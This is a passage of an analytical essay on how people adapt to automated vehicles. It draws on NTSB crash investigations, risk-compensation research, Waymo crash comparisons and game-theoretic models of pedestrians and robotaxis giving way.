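| 0.2 s | The alarm sounds |
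| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer away |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

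She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But it also describes the 26.5-second glance as deliberate, and she had put the phone in place before she set off, so her attention did not simply drift during the trip. Nobody knows how closely she watched the road in her first weeks, because investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her recordings. The crash shows that the assumption was false that evening, but we don't know whether it had been true earlier.

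Hedlund's conditions imply that people adapt less when somebody tightly controls their behavior, and Uber had the means to control its operators. It banned phones and had a camera facing every operator. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Such occasional checks probably missed others, and Uber could have taken the violations as a sign that its assumption about operators was failing.

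About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. The second person was there to record events, but the NTSB points out that a colleague can also spot a hazard and remind the driver of the job. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each vehicle, left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped delaying its own system's emergency braking.

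### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Customers who supervise their own cars get far less training than Uber's operators did, and no employer checks on them. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera checks where they are looking. Each car hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

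Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Drivers might easily use the system for months without meeting a stopped car on a fast highway, so experience would not teach them that they would have to intervene when they did.

In San Antonio, Texas, the driver had a straight line of sight to the stopped car for about 12 seconds before the crash. He had driven his Ford more than 11,000 miles and was looking for a charging station on the navigation screen. The monitoring system warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance was long enough to restart the timer for the next warning.

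The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people viewed road scenes very briefly and only 1 percent of the scenes contained a hazard. Participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. This is a further problem for the assumption that a supervisor will notice hazards, because even one who looks up may miss something that almost never happens.

The crash in Philadelphia is weaker evidence about complacency because the driver's estimated blood alcohol level was about twice the legal limit and the car was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB still concluded that she had relied too much on the automation and was probably using her phone.

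The NTSB reached similar conclusions about overreliance in its earlier investigations of partial automation, including those of fatal crashes of Tesla cars using Autopilot. These investigations show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the NTSB investigates the cases in which nobody took over and has no record of drivers who noticed a failure and steered around it.

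Crash counts also can't show whether supervision gets worse with experience. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation. Tesla reported 2,439 between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Ford reported 35. But most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes from a message board and an inquiry by the NTSB. The NTSB thinks such crashes are probably underreported. The counts also don't include the distance driven or how long each driver had used the system.

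### Does better monitoring restore the assumption?

One could reply that these systems monitored drivers badly and that a better one would keep them watching. Ford says it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to Newsday. The NTSB considers Ford's camera an improvement on sensing the steering wheel alone, but wants NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances and can tell whether a driver is really looking at the road.

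Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers after 3 seconds of looking away, compared with 5 seconds in Ford's system. The car must also warn a driver who has looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds, and only a 2-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. Each of his warnings came only after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds, so a car that met these rules would have warned him sooner.

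The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much such rules could help if a driver has learned the limits and stays just inside them, with W again 2 seconds. Under a 5-second limit that any brief look at the road resets, the driver could look away 80 percent of the time in 5-second glances, and would be too late for 48 percent of hazards. Under the European limits, the driver could repeatedly look away for 3 seconds and then at the road for 2 without a warning. The driver would then be looking away 60 percent of the time and would be too late for 20 percent of hazards. That is less than half the share under the 5-second limit, but still far from the assumption that somebody is always watching.

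It also suggests that developers could make the safety argument more robust by assuming that drivers will eventually do the least the monitor permits, rather than that they will keep behaving as they did in a trial. The Tesla study supports this approach, because its drivers learned what the system would allow and avoided the escalations they presumably disliked most. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that firm safeguards can shape behavior.

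The approach works only if drivers respond to warnings and the monitor measures the right thing. In San Antonio, the driver received a warning 8 seconds before the crash and then spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking away. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds. A driver who is drunk or thinking about something else can still satisfy any rule about where to look.

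Tesla's experience also shows that stronger reminders to pay attention may not be enough. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The following April, after further crashes of cars that had received the change, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

Another possibility is to give drivers more to do. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver and the car steer together. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an IIHS survey in which drivers used to shared steering said they were more willing to take an active role in tricky situations. The survey only covers what drivers said they would do, and buyers of different brands may differ in other ways. But the result fits the laboratory finding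 about handing back control, and shared steering doesn't depend on detecting inattentive drivers.

### Staff who supervise from a distance

Robotaxis with no driver to become complacent may still rely on staff in a remote center. If these staff have to watch video from several vehicles and spot hazards, they face rare failures while handling competing tasks, the conditions in which the laboratory volunteers did worst.

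If remote staff only respond when a vehicle requests help, the safety argument depends on the vehicle detecting trouble instead of on staff staying vigilant between calls. Uber's software did not detect trouble until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Staff who have approved a thousand proposed routes without finding a mistake may still approve the next one without checking it properly. None of the field trials above followed remote staff, so a safety argument that relies on their judgment needs separate measurements of people who have done the job for months.

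## Does adaptation cancel the safety gain?

People can grow bolder around automated vehicles, or less attentive inside them, and still have fewer crashes than before. The effect on public safety depends on how much of the expected gain their new behavior cancels. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut crashes by a share E if nobody behaves differently, but it cuts them by a share O. The offset is then 1 − O/E. In the earlier example of a device that reduced risk by 17.5 percent instead of 25, the offset is 30 percent. An offset of 100 percent means that adaptation has cancelled the whole gain.

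Researchers can get O from crash records, but they can't observe E, because it describes drivers who never adapt and no such drivers exist. Much of the debate about earlier safety devices is about E.

### Antilock brakes on Munich taxis

Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on test tracks, and one analysis of German crash records forecast that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis implies that they would prevent none in the long run, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept.

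*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial of this prediction in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes and collected crash records from 1981 to 1983. The cabs with antilock brakes crashed slightly more often, though not by enough to count as a real difference, and the two groups had different types of crashes. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also collected data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

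Random assignment is the trial's main strength. Private buyers who choose antilock brakes may be more careful than other people, or drive more, and random assignment should even out such differences.

But similar crash rates don't prove that adaptation fully offset the safety gain. If antilock brakes prevented 10 percent of crashes, each group would need roughly 700 crashes to distinguish the difference from chance, and a smaller trial could easily miss it. The behavioral data also can't show what drivers were doing when they crashed, because the researchers began collecting them only in 1985, after the crash records ended.

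The types of crashes may be more informative than the total, which can stay the same when a benefit and a harm offset each other. A 2004 analysis found that antilock brakes reduced crashes between vehicles by 18 percent but increased crashes in which a car ran off the road by 35 percent. The increase may reflect riskier driving, or it may occur because drivers who can still steer during panic braking sometimes steer off the road.

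Studies conflict on whether people drive differently with antilock brakes. Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany found that drivers with antilock brakes went faster, followed more closely and braked later. But when NHTSA measured speeds at the roadside and used license plates to identify which cars had antilock brakes, it found no significant difference in speed on wet or dry roads. The cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average, so a small effect is possible.

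### The dispute over Peltzman's estimates

Peltzman's 1975 study of American car regulations makes the best-known claim that adaptation fully offset a safety gain. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels among the required equipment. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review that he had asked a research assistant to estimate the death rate without the rules, and that comparing the estimate with the actual rate showed no benefit. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the effect on the occupants.

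This result depends heavily on the estimate of deaths without regulation. Suppose 50,000 people die in a year with the rules in force. If the model predicts that 50,000 would also have died without them, adaptation fully offset the safety gain. A modest change to the model can raise that prediction to 55,000, which would mean the rules saved 5,000 lives.

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* argued that Peltzman had chosen some of his model's variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. It reconstructed his equations for changes over time and found that they were unstable and that their results for important factors disagreed with his cross-sectional analysis.

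Economists who re-estimated the offset found it to be much smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering effects of the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Later research in many settings has generally found offsets of less than half the direct effect.

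Watching drivers directly avoids the need for such a model. When Newfoundland began to enforce a seat-belt law, belt use there rose from 16 to 77 percent. Before and after the change, researchers measured drivers' speed, following distance, and behavior at amber lights and in left turns across oncoming traffic, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Behavior changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. However, a 1994 study concluded that people drove faster and less carefully with a belt on.

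In 1949, the British statistician Reuben Smeed answered the already familiar claim that motorists exactly offset the safety gain from better roads by driving faster. He expected some tendency of this kind, but saw no reason why it should leave the number of accidents unchanged. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes his answer.

### Devices that drivers rarely notice

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, and automatic emergency braking acts when the car is about to hit something. A driver may go for months without either system intervening. Hedlund's conditions imply that drivers will adapt less to these systems than to brakes they can feel working.

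Waymo cites an estimate that automatic emergency braking reduces crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead by about 50 percent. If the estimate comes from cars in ordinary traffic, as such estimates usually do, it already includes any effect of drivers adapting to the system. In that case, adaptation may have cancelled part of the safety gain for these crashes, but not all of it. For example, if the system would have prevented 60 percent of them had drivers behaved as before, adaptation cancelled 17 percent of the gain.

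Safety devices can also help people in other cars, the opposite of what Peltzman feared. *Positive Externalities from Active Car Safety Systems* (2010) used a large set of German crash records to show that antilock brakes and stability control reduce the damage when another driver causes the crash.

The evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that adaptation usually cancels the entire safety gain, though it may do so for antilock brakes. Adaptation could plausibly cancel part of the gain, and how much seems to vary with the device. But most of this research looked at drivers adapting to devices in the cars they drove. The people who adapt to a robotaxi are outside it, so the size of the offset could be quite different.

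### Robotaxi crash totals

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That September, Waymo announced that the cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77), and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. These totals include crashes that other people caused.

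Waymo uses a method published by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The method compares the crashes Waymo must report to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

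In an independent comparison by IIHS, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 crash records from 2021 to 2024, many of them duplicates, to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. After reading each account, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of these crashes to the police. Those included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

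| City | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes, according to Waymo | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024, according to Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% fewer | 3% more (two crashes) |
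| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% fewer | not covered |

The two comparisons disagree most about San Francisco, if we exclude Austin, where Teoh and colleagues had only two crashes to go on. They disagree partly because Waymo's comparison counts only injury crashes. When Teoh and colleagues did the same, they found 76 percent fewer in San Francisco, although Waymo had only five such crashes there. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is also much higher, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and they don't adjust it for unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the estimated safety gain by more than a moderate amount of adaptation would.

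Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car, which left fewer people to injure. But this can't explain most of the gain, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent less common, and Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

### What the totals rule out

These totals already include any crashes with Waymo's cars that happened because people adapted, such as pedestrians stepping out later or drivers cutting in closer. So the totals are strong evidence that adaptation has not erased the safety benefit for crashes involving these cars.

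Adaptation is unlikely to have cancelled the safety gain. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, notes in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A robotaxi avoids the crashes that a human driver would have caused in those states, however boldly other people behave around it.

Even a small offset can make the crash rate in a safety case badly wrong, although the cars remain far safer than human drivers. Suppose, with an invented figure, that Waymo's cars would have had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers if nobody had adapted. The actual reduction was 82 percent, so adaptation would have offset only 9 percent of the expected reduction. But the cars would have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers have, instead of 10, which is 80 percent more than the developers expected.

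### Is the gain shrinking?

A total over several years can hide a fading safety gain. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, people took more care because the change seemed dangerous. Motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent but were back to normal within six weeks. Road deaths also fell, then returned to their earlier level in about two years. The total for those two years would still have shown fewer deaths, even though the improvement was disappearing.

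Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed. Waymo had only 16 such crashes in 2023, so chance could easily account for the fall. Even a real fall wouldn't show that people had stopped adapting. If people's bolder behavior raised the crash rate by 30 percent while better software halved it, the rate would still drop by 35 percent. Waymo also moved into new areas during these years, and its cars' driving style may have changed.

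Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes has been steady. The company told Claims Journal (2026) that it had 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 56.7 million miles. The figure was 82 percent at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. But each figure includes all the earlier miles, so recent changes show up in it slowly.

Subtracting one cumulative total from the next gives a rough estimate of the reduction in a single quarter. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that Waymo counted 707 fewer injury crashes than expected up to March 2026. By June the number was 841. With the published percentages, these counts imply a reduction of between 80 and 86 percent for April to June, so there is no sign of a sudden loss. If the reduction in that quarter had been only 70 percent, the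 cumulative reduction would still have been about 80 percent.

This calculation assumes that Waymo did not revise its earlier counts or benchmarks. The company sometimes updates its methods, and Waymo (2025) describes a change to the set of outcomes it reports. Waymo usually pools all software versions because smaller samples make differences harder to detect. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall benefit, but it removes much of the information needed to study adaptation.

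### Crashes from behind

How often other drivers hit an automated car from behind depends on how closely they follow it and how well they anticipate its braking. Among the two-vehicle crashes of driverless Waymo cars, Teoh and colleagues found 13 in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind and 2 in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent lower and its rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91 percent lower.

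With so few crashes, Waymo's cars could plausibly be hit anywhere from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often than cars driven by humans. This is still evidence against a large increase, such as might occur if drivers followed automated cars much more closely. But the relevant comparison is with how often people would hit Waymo's cars if they had not adapted, and that rate could be lower than the observed one.

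Waymo's newer data show a similar imbalance, although they combine crashes in which its cars hit another vehicle with those in which they were hit. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected from the benchmark. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 expected. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark. The simplest explanation, which doesn't require adaptation, is that an automated car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can stop others from hitting it.

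Yearly counts of crashes from behind would be more useful, but 13 crashes are too few to divide by year. At the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found, Waymo would need to drive more than 500 million miles in the first period alone before a 25 percent increase in that rate in the next period could be distinguished from chance.

### Crashes that happen elsewhere

Crash comparisons of this kind leave out crashes that involve no automated car. A cyclist who learns that automated cars always yield might ride out in front of a human-driven car, and the resulting crash would not appear in Waymo's totals.

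*The perils of perfect performance* (Thompson, Read and colleagues, 2020) explored this with an agent-based model, which simulates individual road users who follow simple rules and learn from their encounters. Five hundred cyclists and 2,000 human-driven cars moved around a grid of 4,356 intersections without traffic lights. The automated cars always yielded and never hit anyone.

Each cyclist has an expectation, V, of meeting an automated car. After an encounter with one, V rises by

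ΔV = k(λ − V)

where λ is the highest value V can reach and k is the learning rate. If λ is 1 and k is 0.2, V goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. A cyclist who meets no automated cars for long enough gradually loses the expectation. The higher V is, the less likely the cyclist is to yield at an intersection. Human drivers learn too, and become more careful as they meet more cyclists.

When the researchers added 500 flawless automated cars, conflicts (potential crashes) between cyclists and human-driven cars rose by 2.6 percent, from 54.7 to 56.1 per time step. Adding 500 human-driven cars instead raised them by about 15 percent.

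In a second experiment, automated cars gradually replaced all the human-driven ones. Conflicts fell more slowly than the number of human drivers until about half the cars were automated, and then more quickly. Because cyclists stopped less often, they traveled faster and met the remaining human drivers more often, so those drivers learned to take more care. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would happen on real roads.

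They also suggest that automated cars may need to look clearly different so that cyclists don't confuse them with other cars, but their results don't really support this. Making automated cars easier to recognize had almost no effect on conflicts, apparently because recognition in the model changes how fast cyclists learn and doesn't help them decide whether to yield to a particular car. The model shows how harm could spread to other vehicles, but the 2.6 percent is not a forecast, because the model leaves out human drivers' adaptation to automated cars and doesn't represent real traffic volumes.

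Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the safety gain across a whole city. Suppose automated cars drive 5 percent of all miles, with a crash rate 80 percent below that of the human drivers they replaced. This lowers the city's overall crash rate by 4 percent. If people's new habits then raise the crash rate of the remaining human-driven cars by 4.2 percent, the city loses that gain, even though the automated cars' own record is as good as before. In the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo drove only about one mile for every 4,400 driven by humans in the same areas, so researchers could not have detected such an effect in citywide crash figures.

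### Isolating the effect of adaptation

To isolate adaptation, researchers would have to vary how long people have lived with automated vehicles while keeping the vehicles the same. The Munich researchers could randomize individual taxis because each driver was responding to the brakes in his own cab. In another experiment, NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for one month with antilock brakes and one month without, so it could compare each driver across the two months. Neither design carries over directly to robotaxis, because pedestrians and other drivers meet whichever cars happen to come by. Researchers would have to randomize whole districts instead.

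For example, a company planning to enter 20 similar districts could choose ten at random and start there a year early. Once it operates in all 20, it would run identical software in them during the same months and count how often drivers cut in close to its vehicles. Suppose this happens 3 times per 1,000 km in the early districts and twice in the others. Since the software and the season are the same, the extra year of experience is the likely reason for the 50 percent difference. The gap should narrow as people in the later districts gain experience, and if it didn't, the districts probably differed from the start.

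This design would probably underestimate adaptation, because people travel between districts and watch videos of robotaxis online. It also relies on close cut-ins, which are common enough to count within months. To include harm to people who never meet an automated car, researchers would need to count every crash in each district, which would take much larger fleets and more time.

Waymo's expansion is a rough, unrandomized version of this experiment. Waymo's public service started in Phoenix in 2020, reached San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that. In Austin, the company started operating on a limited scale in 2024. By Waymo's figures, the reduction in injury crashes is larger in Austin and Atlanta than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, as one would expect if people grow bolder with experience. But San Francisco has the largest reduction, and Waymo's cars have more injury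 crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Phoenix. A better test would compare the same software release in older and newer cities over the same months, using the behavior of other road users around human-driven cars to adjust for differences between the cities.

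## Can a vehicle stop people exploiting its caution?

A company with safe robotaxis may still lose customers if the cars give way so often that passengers arrive late. It can't easily change what pedestrians and other drivers want, but it can make its cars give way less often. People who go first would then be taking a risk again, as they do with human drivers. But those who were used to the cars' old behaviour would have to learn the new one.

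### The freezing robot problem

Once a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planning software rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot may stop. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. They attributed it to software that predicts each person's movement separately, not to people exploiting the robot's caution. Such software has to allow for everywhere each person might go, and in a crowd these areas soon cover the whole floor.

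According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot could predict everyone's path perfectly and still freeze. Suppose a row of people is walking toward it with half a meter between them. They would step aside if the robot kept coming, but software that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap wide enough to pass through.

The original remedy was therefore to write software that predicts that people will help avoid a collision. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in 488 runs with a robot crossing 6 meters of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In crowds of nearly one person per square meter, the cooperative software did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. Software that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative software.

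Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, also use "freezing" for a vehicle that gets stuck because people have learned that it always stops. Modeling cooperation doesn't help much here, because these people have no need to make room. In the European shuttle trials where most people kept their distance, some pedestrians appeared to learn within a few days that the vehicles would stop, and began stepping in front of them on purpose. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, estimate that this happened about once every three hours, which is far too rarely to freeze a shuttle.

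### The Sequential Chicken model

The game of chicken, like Millard-Ball's crosswalk version of it, has a single move. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) extended chicken to a series of moves, in a model called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. The car is y squares from that point and the pedestrian is x squares from it, and the pair (y, x) is the state of the game. On each turn, both choose a speed at the same moment, slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They can't steer, signal or stop completely. Slowing down loses time, and arriving together is much worse for both of them.

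The value of a state, v(y, x), is what each player can expect from there on if both play as well as possible. It depends on the values of the four states that could come next:

| | Pedestrian goes slow | Pedestrian goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car goes fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

A computer can solve the game backward, starting from the states where one player has already crossed or the players have collided. If one player is clearly closer, that player goes first. The difficult states are the ones where both would arrive at the same time.

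Suppose, in a simplified version, that the two players are level. If only one slows down, that player loses 1 second and the other goes first and loses no time. If both slow down or neither does, they stay level and are one turn closer, and any player who slowed still loses 1 second. If they are level after the last turn, they collide, which counts as losing 100 seconds for each player.

Let L be the expected loss from still being level after the current turn, and s the probability that the other player slows down. Going fast has an expected loss of (1 − s)L, and slowing down has an expected loss of 1 + sL. At the equilibrium where both players choose at random, these must be equal, because otherwise each player would always choose the option with the smaller loss. So s = (L − 1) / 2L, and the expected loss before the turn is (L + 1) / 2, which is the value of L for the previous turn.

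| Turns left | L, in seconds | Chance that each player slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 8% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 38% |
| 4 | 13.4 | 46% |
| 1 | 100 | 49.5% |

Both parties become more likely to slow down as they get closer, and usually one gives way early. But about 1 in 240 of these encounters ends in a collision.

The equilibrium requires that risk, because the pedestrian has a reason to wait only if the car might keep going. If the car is certain to slow down on the last turn, the pedestrian can go fast on that turn without danger, and so has no reason to slow down on any earlier one. The car then does best to give way at once, and the same thing happens at the next encounter.

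### Testing the model on people

The size of the threat needed depends on how much time people would give up to avoid a collision. Camara, Dickinson and Fox tried to measure this in virtual reality, using a simulated car that approached at 30 km/h and never slowed below 15 km/h. Participants crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters in one experiment and 12 of 130 in another. In the first experiment, the successful crossings mostly came after the early trials, from people who had learned roughly how the car drove. When a smaller vehicle on a park path slowed to 4 km/h, participants crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters.

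Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to the vehicle's lower speed. That is plausible, but the vehicle and the setting had changed too, and only six people took part in the park experiment. The model fitted the data best when it assumed that participants put no value on saving time. A designer can't use that result to work out how much risk would make people wait.

The University of Lincoln experiment in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (April 2026) was the first to run the model on a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed 20 times in front of a small automated buggy. In 572 recorded states, the pedestrian and the buggy were due to arrive at about the same time, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of these. The model fitted best when a collision was counted as only as bad as a 3-second delay.

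The 57 percent isn't a good measure of boldness because the experimenter adjusted the buggy's starting distance after each crossing, moving it closer if the pedestrian had won and farther away if the buggy had won. This pushes the result toward an even split however bold people are.

The 3-second figure is also hard to apply to a street. The buggy moved at no more than 0.2 m/s (0.7 km/h), and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar factor. A passenger held down a switch that cut the motors when released, and participants knew from the instructions that the passenger would step in if they were in danger. The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the switch.

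With so little danger, the 3 seconds may measure how much people dislike failing a crossing or having a vehicle come very close. Camara and Fox report about the same figure from an earlier experiment in which two people walked toward each other with no vehicle. A company would be reckless to use the 3-second figure for a real car. In the simplified game, lowering the penalty for a collision from 100 seconds to 3 raises the share of level encounters that end in a collision from 0.4 percent to 16 percent.

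The model predicted fairly well how people slowed down, except in the last meter, where it predicted that about half would give way and nearly everyone did. But the experiment had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show that the threat made anyone more likely to wait.

### Is a deliberate threat acceptable?

Human drivers also endanger pedestrians, but few mean to. In Millard-Ball's game, pedestrians wait because a driver might be drunk or distracted. A company that wanted its software to have the same effect would have to program the danger in. Camara and Fox say it would be unethical to cause occasional crashes deliberately, and warn that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated, and so as murder instead of manslaughter.

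In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should ever drive toward pedestrians when someone who didn't move might be hurt. They noted that a careful human driver sometimes edges forward through a group of people, but would not do so if the group was standing around a casualty in the road. They added that software may not recognize the difference.

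The Scottish Law Commission reported that of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favor, mostly with limits. Several worried about disabled people. A threat doesn't work on a blind person who hasn't noticed the car, or a wheelchair user who can't get out of its way quickly. On the other side, the developer Wayve expected that automated cars would need to edge forward in most city centers. Fox wrote that to make any progress, a vehicle must be able to carry out a credible threat, though it would do so extremely rarely.

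His later work with Camara offers a way to avoid the objection. The equations require a penalty for the pedestrian who pushes in front of the car, but this doesn't have to be a collision. A small, frequent penalty can replace a large, rare one, and people dislike having a vehicle come too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the outer edge of personal space at about 1.2 meters. In the notation of the earlier inequality for exploitation, if d is the discomfort of having the vehicle too close, going first is worthwhile when g is greater than p × L + d. Even if p is zero, people will wait when d is greater than g. If the Lincoln figure measures discomfort, it would deter somebody who stood to save 2 seconds, but not somebody who stood to save 5.

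This is much better for a safety proof, because a programmed chance of collision contradicts a guarantee that the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian, while causing discomfort doesn't, as long as the car can still stop. That condition limits the car's speed. With a half-second response and braking of 6 m/s², a car can come within 1.2 meters of someone and still stop only if it is traveling below about 6.6 km/h. At 30 km/h, it needs about 10 meters to stop. The method might therefore suit a delivery robot or a car creeping through a crowd, but it would hardly suit a car on an open street.

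Discomfort may also wear off. Camara and Fox say it arises when the car can still brake but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way, and so has to trust the car. Someone who has seen the car stop at half a meter a hundred times may trust it completely. The designers would then have to bring the car even closer, or accept that p × L, not discomfort, had deterred people. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to test this.

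### What Waymo changed

Waymo hasn't described a threat of this kind, but it has made its cars more assertive (Bindley, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, The Wall Street Journal, December 2, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

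When a Waymo car reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver, it used to reliably let the other driver go. Bindley said in an NPR interview, which WUKY carried as *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, that a Waymo that gets there first is now more likely to take its turn. Waymo's cars will also now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

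This is the nearest thing to a documented case of designers relaxing a cautious policy because it held up traffic, but it only partly supports the earlier reasoning about incentives. Waymo did not say that people had been exploiting its cars. Nor does anything it said show that it reduced the cars' safety distances, since a car that takes its turn at a stop sign can still brake for anyone who pulls out.

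Bindley also collected incidents. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, but state law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. In another incident, Marc Schreiber was walking through a crosswalk when a Waymo car surprised him by starting to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end. He concluded that the company had made the software more aggressive.

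He was right that the software had changed, but that doesn't explain why the car moved off when it did. Ludwick would not discuss particular cases of rule-breaking, and Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. A missed sign or a map error could have caused the U-turn. Schreiber's encounter more closely matches the change Ludwick described, but nobody has shown that the old software would have waited longer.

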